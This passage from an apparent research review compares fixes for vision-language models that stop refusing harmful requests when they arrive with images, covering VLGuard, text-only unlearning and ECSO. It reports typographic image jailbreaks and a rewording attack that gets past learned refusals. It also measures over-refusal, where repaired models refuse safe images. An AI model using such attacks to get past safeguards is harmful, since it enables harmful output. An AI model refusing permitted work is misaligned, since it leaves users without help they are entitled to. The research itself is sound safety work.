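Two fifths of the change from VLGuard training was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the refusals. The rest may have contributed mainly to over-refusal. Repeating the experiment with Vicuna supports this, since merging cut refusals of safe questions from 92.8 to 31.1 per cent while ASR stayed at about 1 per cent. But Vicuna's image accuracy reached only 49.4 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent before any safety training.

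Merging shows that refusals and visual skills can coexist in one set of weights. It doesn't show that fine-tuning had erased the refusals, because neither ingredient was the original language model. A merge that tested forgetting would move the VLM's language weights part of the way back towards the backbone's:

W = α · W(backbone) + (1 − α) · W(VLM)

If refusals returned as α increased and the model could still interpret images, fine-tuning would be a likely cause of the failures. Running the test with and without images would show which failures fine-tuning explains.

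### Repairs that use only text

Text-only repairs are a better test because the explanations predict different results for them. The results vary widely even on FigStep's typeset instructions alone. The figures are attack success rates (ASR) in per cent.

| Study and VLM | Before | After text-only training | After image-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.4 | 87.0 | 0 |
| Lee, Tulu-2 VLM | 94.8 | 87.6 | 21.0 |
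| Ding, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Ding, Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.5 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Ding, InternVL2.5-8B | 38.8 | 30.6 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues found that text-only refusal training carried over strongly to image inputs in two of their three models, though Qwen2-VL's starting score may be a mistake because it is identical to the model's score on another test in the same table. Zong and colleagues found almost no carry-over. This may be partly because they mixed text-only refusals with 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, which could have taught the model to keep answering whenever it receives an image.

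Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, report the strongest carry-over. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted outputs, and changed only the language model part of the VLM, using text alone. Their objective was to minimise

L = −0.5 · L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + KL(original, new)

The minus sign makes harmful answers less likely. The second term makes refusals of the same requests more likely, and the third keeps the model's output on harmless text close to the original. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, ASR as judged by Llama Guard fell from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent on one set of image attacks and from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent on another. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed at about 68 per cent. Unlearning with FigStep's images instead took over six times as long and left ASR at 28.5 and 21.0 per cent.

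These results count against the view that a VLM needs training with images to resist image-based attacks. They are weaker evidence about forgetting, because the first term penalises harmful text whatever the request. It could therefore block a harmful answer even if the model had never forgotten how to refuse, or had failed to recognise the harm in the picture.

In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that text-only repairs look so good partly because the text in many image benchmarks already reveals the harm. They had a judge model classify inputs with and without their images. On VLSafe, it classified 91.4 per cent of inputs as unsafe with the image and 91.1 per cent from the text alone. The difference was below one percentage point on all four benchmarks they checked. A model can therefore pass such tests by refusing the text, without using the image.

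They also repeated text-only unlearning on LLaVA, but their model scored zero on two tests of visual ability because it produced repetitive text. A model in that state gives few harmful answers simply because it gives few coherent ones. Chakraborty and colleagues' version still answered visual questions well, so the damage may come from differences in how the two were trained. Ordinary fine-tuning on text refusals, however, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe responses on VLSafe from 25.3 to 99.6 per cent and barely changed most of its visual scores.

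Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text is harmless by itself. They counted both refusals and answers with a suitable warning as safe.

| Safe responses on VLSBench, per cent | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 6.6 | 8.7 | 13.8 |
| Fine-tuning on text refusals | 14.0 | 14.7 | 67.4 |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard | 21.3 | 28.0 | 78.4 |

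The LLaVA results are close to what the missing-training explanation predicts. Training on text refusals barely helped when the text didn't reveal the harm. But training on VLGuard didn't help much either, so training with images is not enough if the examples are too few or too simple. For Qwen2-VL, by contrast, text-only training achieved more than four fifths of VLGuard's improvement, perhaps because a model that interprets images better can apply what it learned from text to them.

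VLSBench contains only unsafe image-text pairs, so even a model that added a warning to every response would score well. Ding and colleagues used MSSBench, which pairs the same everyday request with one picture that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe. After text-only training, Qwen2-VL responded correctly to 4 per cent of the unsafe situations, compared with 5 per cent before.

### Replacing the image with a description

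If images suppress refusals that the model still has, removing the image should restore them without any training. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, using five VLMs and harmful questions from VLSafe. Four of the five gave harmless responses only about 20 per cent of the time when the questions came with photographs, but all five did so close to 100 per cent of the time when the photographs were removed. Fine-tuning had left the models' refusals almost intact for openly harmful text like this.

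Their repair, ECSO, makes use of this in four steps:

1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives the answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the VLM writes a description of the image, guided by the request.
4. It answers again from the description and the request, without the image.

The second step works because VLMs are good at recognising harm in a finished answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified over 95 per cent of 1,000 of its own responses, with or without the image. On eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, tested with generated pictures that included typeset words, ECSO raised the model's rate of harmless responses from 48.8 to 86.4 per cent. The paper gives a starting average of 32.1, but its category figures average 48.8, which is consistent with the reported improvement.

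ECSO's harmless rate was even higher than the 81.9 per cent for the same questions asked as text alone. Gou and colleagues attribute this to the prompt in the last step, which tells the model to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way". That instruction makes it harder to attribute ECSO's improvement to removing the image. On VLSafe, ECSO raised LLaVA's harmless rate by 71.3 points, to 91.8 per cent. When Gou and colleagues put the image back in the last step and kept the description, the rate was still 85.6 per cent. So only about 6 of the 71 points depended on leaving the image out, even though removing the image is enough to restore most refusals on VLSafe. The image had a larger effect on MM-SafetyBench, where it conveys the harm.

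Gou and colleagues also replaced VLGuard's reference answers with answers that LLaVA had generated through ECSO, then fine-tuned LLaVA on them. The resulting model was at least as safe as one fine-tuned on the original answers. Since LLaVA produced the new answers, it must already have been able to respond safely to many of these requests. This is better evidence than VLGuard's own success that LLaVA kept its ability to refuse, though someone still had to choose the harmful requests.

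Descriptions help much less when the danger depends on combining a picture with an innocent question. On 200 VLSBench image-question pairs, replacing the image with a caption raised Qwen2-VL-7B's safe responses from 16.0 to 22.5 per cent but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's from 17.0 to 11.5 per cent. Two language models with no vision training did little better when given the question and caption. Qwen2.5-7B responded safely 22.0 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 33.5 per cent. Because text-only models fail in the same way, neither forgetting nor the image format explains most of these failures, unless the captions left out the danger. The language models' own safety training seems to have covered such situations poorly, even when they were described in words.

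Adding a safety prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe responses on a subset of VLSBench from 6.6 to 44.5 per cent. The model therefore already had some of the ability needed to respond safely but didn't use it unprompted, although the prompt may also have led it to give warnings where none were needed.

### Did the repaired models learn to recognise harm?

A model can also reach a low ASR by refusing too much. Guo and colleagues asked VLGuard-trained versions of LLaVA to describe safe images, and the models often refused. They found the same problem with AdaShield, which adds protective instructions to the prompt without changing the weights.

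Ding and colleagues' results on MSSBench show how much of a repair can consist of over-refusal. After VLGuard training, Qwen2-VL responded correctly to 62.1 per cent of the unsafe situations, up from 5.0, but to only 64.4 per cent of the safe ones, down from 99.2. A model that ignored the picture would respond the same way in safe and unsafe situations, so its two scores would add up to about 100. Qwen2-VL's add up to 126.5, compared with 104.2 before training, which suggests that it also learned to use some of the relevant information in the pictures. Ding and colleagues' conclusion that the model refuses most images and doesn't recognise the danger is therefore slightly too harsh.

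The poor agreement between keyword matching and Llama Guard is a particular problem when evaluating repairs, which often change how a model words its refusals. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, adding image captions to VLGuard's harmful instructions raised Qwen2.5-14B's keyword-based ASR from 11.1 to 79.9 per cent. When they read the responses, they found that the model had often declined without using the expected phrases. Human ratings also support VLGuard's main effect. In Zong and colleagues' blind comparisons, raters preferred the repaired LLaVA models' responses to harmful inputs at least 90 per cent of the time, although each test used only 30 examples.

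Chen and colleagues found that models trained on VLGuard partly learned to respond to phrasing, because the dataset's harmful and harmless requests tend to be worded differently. Small changes of wording that kept the meaning raised the repaired LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR from under 1 per cent to about half. Similar changes to harmless requests raised refusals from under 5 per cent to over 90. Part of the rise in ASR came from allowing three attempts per request, since the unrepaired model's ASR also rose, from 64 to 90 per cent. But a single attempt still succeeded about a quarter of the time, and rewording without the misleading cue had little effect. At least some of the refusals that VLGuard produced were therefore newly learned responses to wording, not a recovery of the backbone's safety alignment.

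Chen and colleagues also tried unlearning methods that don't use refusals as labels. One of them pushes the hidden states for harmful inputs towards a random vector. It lowered ASR on VLGuard to 1.3 per cent, and the rate rose to only 10.2 per cent after the rewording attack. But 94 per cent of the model's responses to harmful requests were irrelevant. The model refused 4.8 per cent of the requests, slightly fewer than the 5.7 per cent LLaVA refused before the repair.
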